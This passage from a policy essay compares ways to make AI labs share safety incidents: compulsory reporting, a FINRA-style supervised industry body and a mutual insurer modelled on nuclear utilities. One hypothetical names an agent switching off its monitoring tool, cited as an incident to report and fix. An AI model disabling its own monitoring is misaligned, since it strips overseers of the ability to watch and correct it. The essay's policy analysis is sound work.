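Toledo Edison's report to the NRC about Davis-Besse had the same limitation. If California or the EU wanted labs to learn from one another, it could have a technical body remove sensitive details from reports and send each lesson to every lab. With only a handful of labs, the body would have the same trouble hiding which one wrote a report.

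Compulsory reporting can also discourage labs from looking for incidents. The deadlines in both places start when a lab learns of an incident, so a lab that watches its agents closely will have more to report than one that doesn't. A lab may also be less frank with an official who could punish it than with an engineer who wants to fix the same fault.

### Self-regulation under government supervision

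*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve its main rules and can overturn its decisions. More than 3,000 competing firms belong to FINRA, and a firm that refuses to join can't trade securities for the public.

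Thomas thinks AI labs need the same compulsion. Anthropic gave up a safety guarantee for its new models in early 2026, saying it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every lab above a certain size to join the Frontier Model Forum, which would write binding rules. The law would also protect this cooperation from antitrust claims, which would lower L. If the rules included fault reporting, compulsory membership would also raise R, because every member would have to contribute.

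FINRA is good evidence that fierce competitors can accept a common overseer. It also suggests that compulsion can replace the incentive firms have to police each other when one firm's failure hurts them all. When a small broker cheats its clients, most of the other 3,000 firms suffer little, so they would have little reason to police it voluntarily.

However, FINRA is weaker evidence that competitors will be candid with one another, because brokers open their records to FINRA's examiners rather than to other brokers. FINRA publishes an annual report on the problems its examiners find, usually without naming the firms. It has thousands of members, so a common problem could be almost any firm's. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, which would make an unnamed lab easier to identify.

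Labs also risk revealing more to their rivals than brokers do. A broker that admits it failed to supervise a salesman tells its rivals nothing they could use to win clients, but an AI body would need to know about training methods and unreleased models. Thomas would give every member lab a seat on the body's board. If directors from rival labs could read one another's test results, information would leak between rivals through the board. Thomas would also add independent directors, and they or the body's staff could handle the sensitive files.

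Thomas sees advantages in a small membership, since a supervisor could watch a dozen labs closely, whereas Bernie Madoff could hide a huge fraud among thousands of brokers. With more money, the Frontier Model Forum could also hire people to analyse every report. FINRA has a budget of $1.3 billion from industry fees, more than 400 times the Forum's revenue.

FINRA's way of changing rules could also help labs share lessons. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the Commission then has 60 days to reverse it. If one lab told the Forum that an agent had switched off its monitoring tool, the Forum could use a similar process to promptly require every lab to deny its agents access to such tools. Rivals would get the remedy without being told which lab had needed it, though they might guess.

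Thomas's body could also suspend a model that broke its rules, so a lab might hesitate to report a fault that could take its product off the market. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to launch their standards body without government oversight, which would give it less power to make reluctant labs contribute.

### Sharing one another's losses

A mutual insurer belongs to the companies it insures, so each of them has a financial stake in the others' accidents and a reason to share safety information that could prevent them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a December 2025 paper by Trout, who works for an AI insurer, proposes that governments require frontier labs to insure against certain catastrophes and encourage them to form a mutual.

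The proposal is meant to reduce free riding on the industry's reputation. In a mutual insurer, labs would pay for a careless rival's disaster through their premiums, so they would have a reason to watch that rival and warn it. They could also vote for the insurer's board, which Trout considers the closest practical way to let competitors vote on each other's behaviour.

The 1975 law that pooled nuclear utilities' liability did not make them share safety information. Trout notes that the law would have required them to pay only after an accident, whereas the mutual insurer they formed after Three Mile Island collected premiums in advance. A yearly bill is harder to ignore than a debt that may never come due. But the utilities began paying such premiums only after the accident had frightened them, so it's hard to tell whether the premiums or the fear mattered more.

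A mutual may also change S less than its supporters hope. Suppose five labs formed one with $2 billion of cover for each lab, the minimum Trout suggests. If an accident at one lab used up its cover and all five rebuilt the fund equally, each would pay $400 million. S would rise from $5 billion to $5.4 billion, and the company in the example would still lose $16 million by warning its rival. It would break even only if each lab's share were $2 billion, which would require $10 billion of cover for each lab.

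The conditions of the insurance could matter more than the pooled losses. The nuclear mutual makes INPO membership a condition of cover. An AI mutual could similarly insure only labs that reported their faults and let it share the lessons. That would raise R without relying on a large shared loss. Labs could also lend engineers to the mutual, as utilities do to INPO.

However, premiums could have the opposite effect. A lab that expected its bill to rise each time it admitted a near miss would admit fewer of them. The mutual could instead charge more when it discovered a fault that a lab had hidden, but it would need inspectors good enough to find one. Trout accepts that insurers may struggle to judge an individual lab's technical risk and may have to set prices by cruder measures, such as the size of its business. Premiums set this way would neither discourage nor encourage candour.

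Large technology companies might prefer to insure themselves. Many own a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. A lab covered by its own captive would have no stake in a rival's losses, so Trout would not let pure captives satisfy the requirement. Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't provide enough cover. Trout expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million for each lab, based on conversations with people in the industry.

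Companies whose fortunes are more closely tied can also become more secretive towards the public. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. Trout recounts that other nuclear utilities pressed for a settlement and the case ended abruptly. Labs that insured one another would have more reason both to warn each other about a fault and to help each other hide it from the public.
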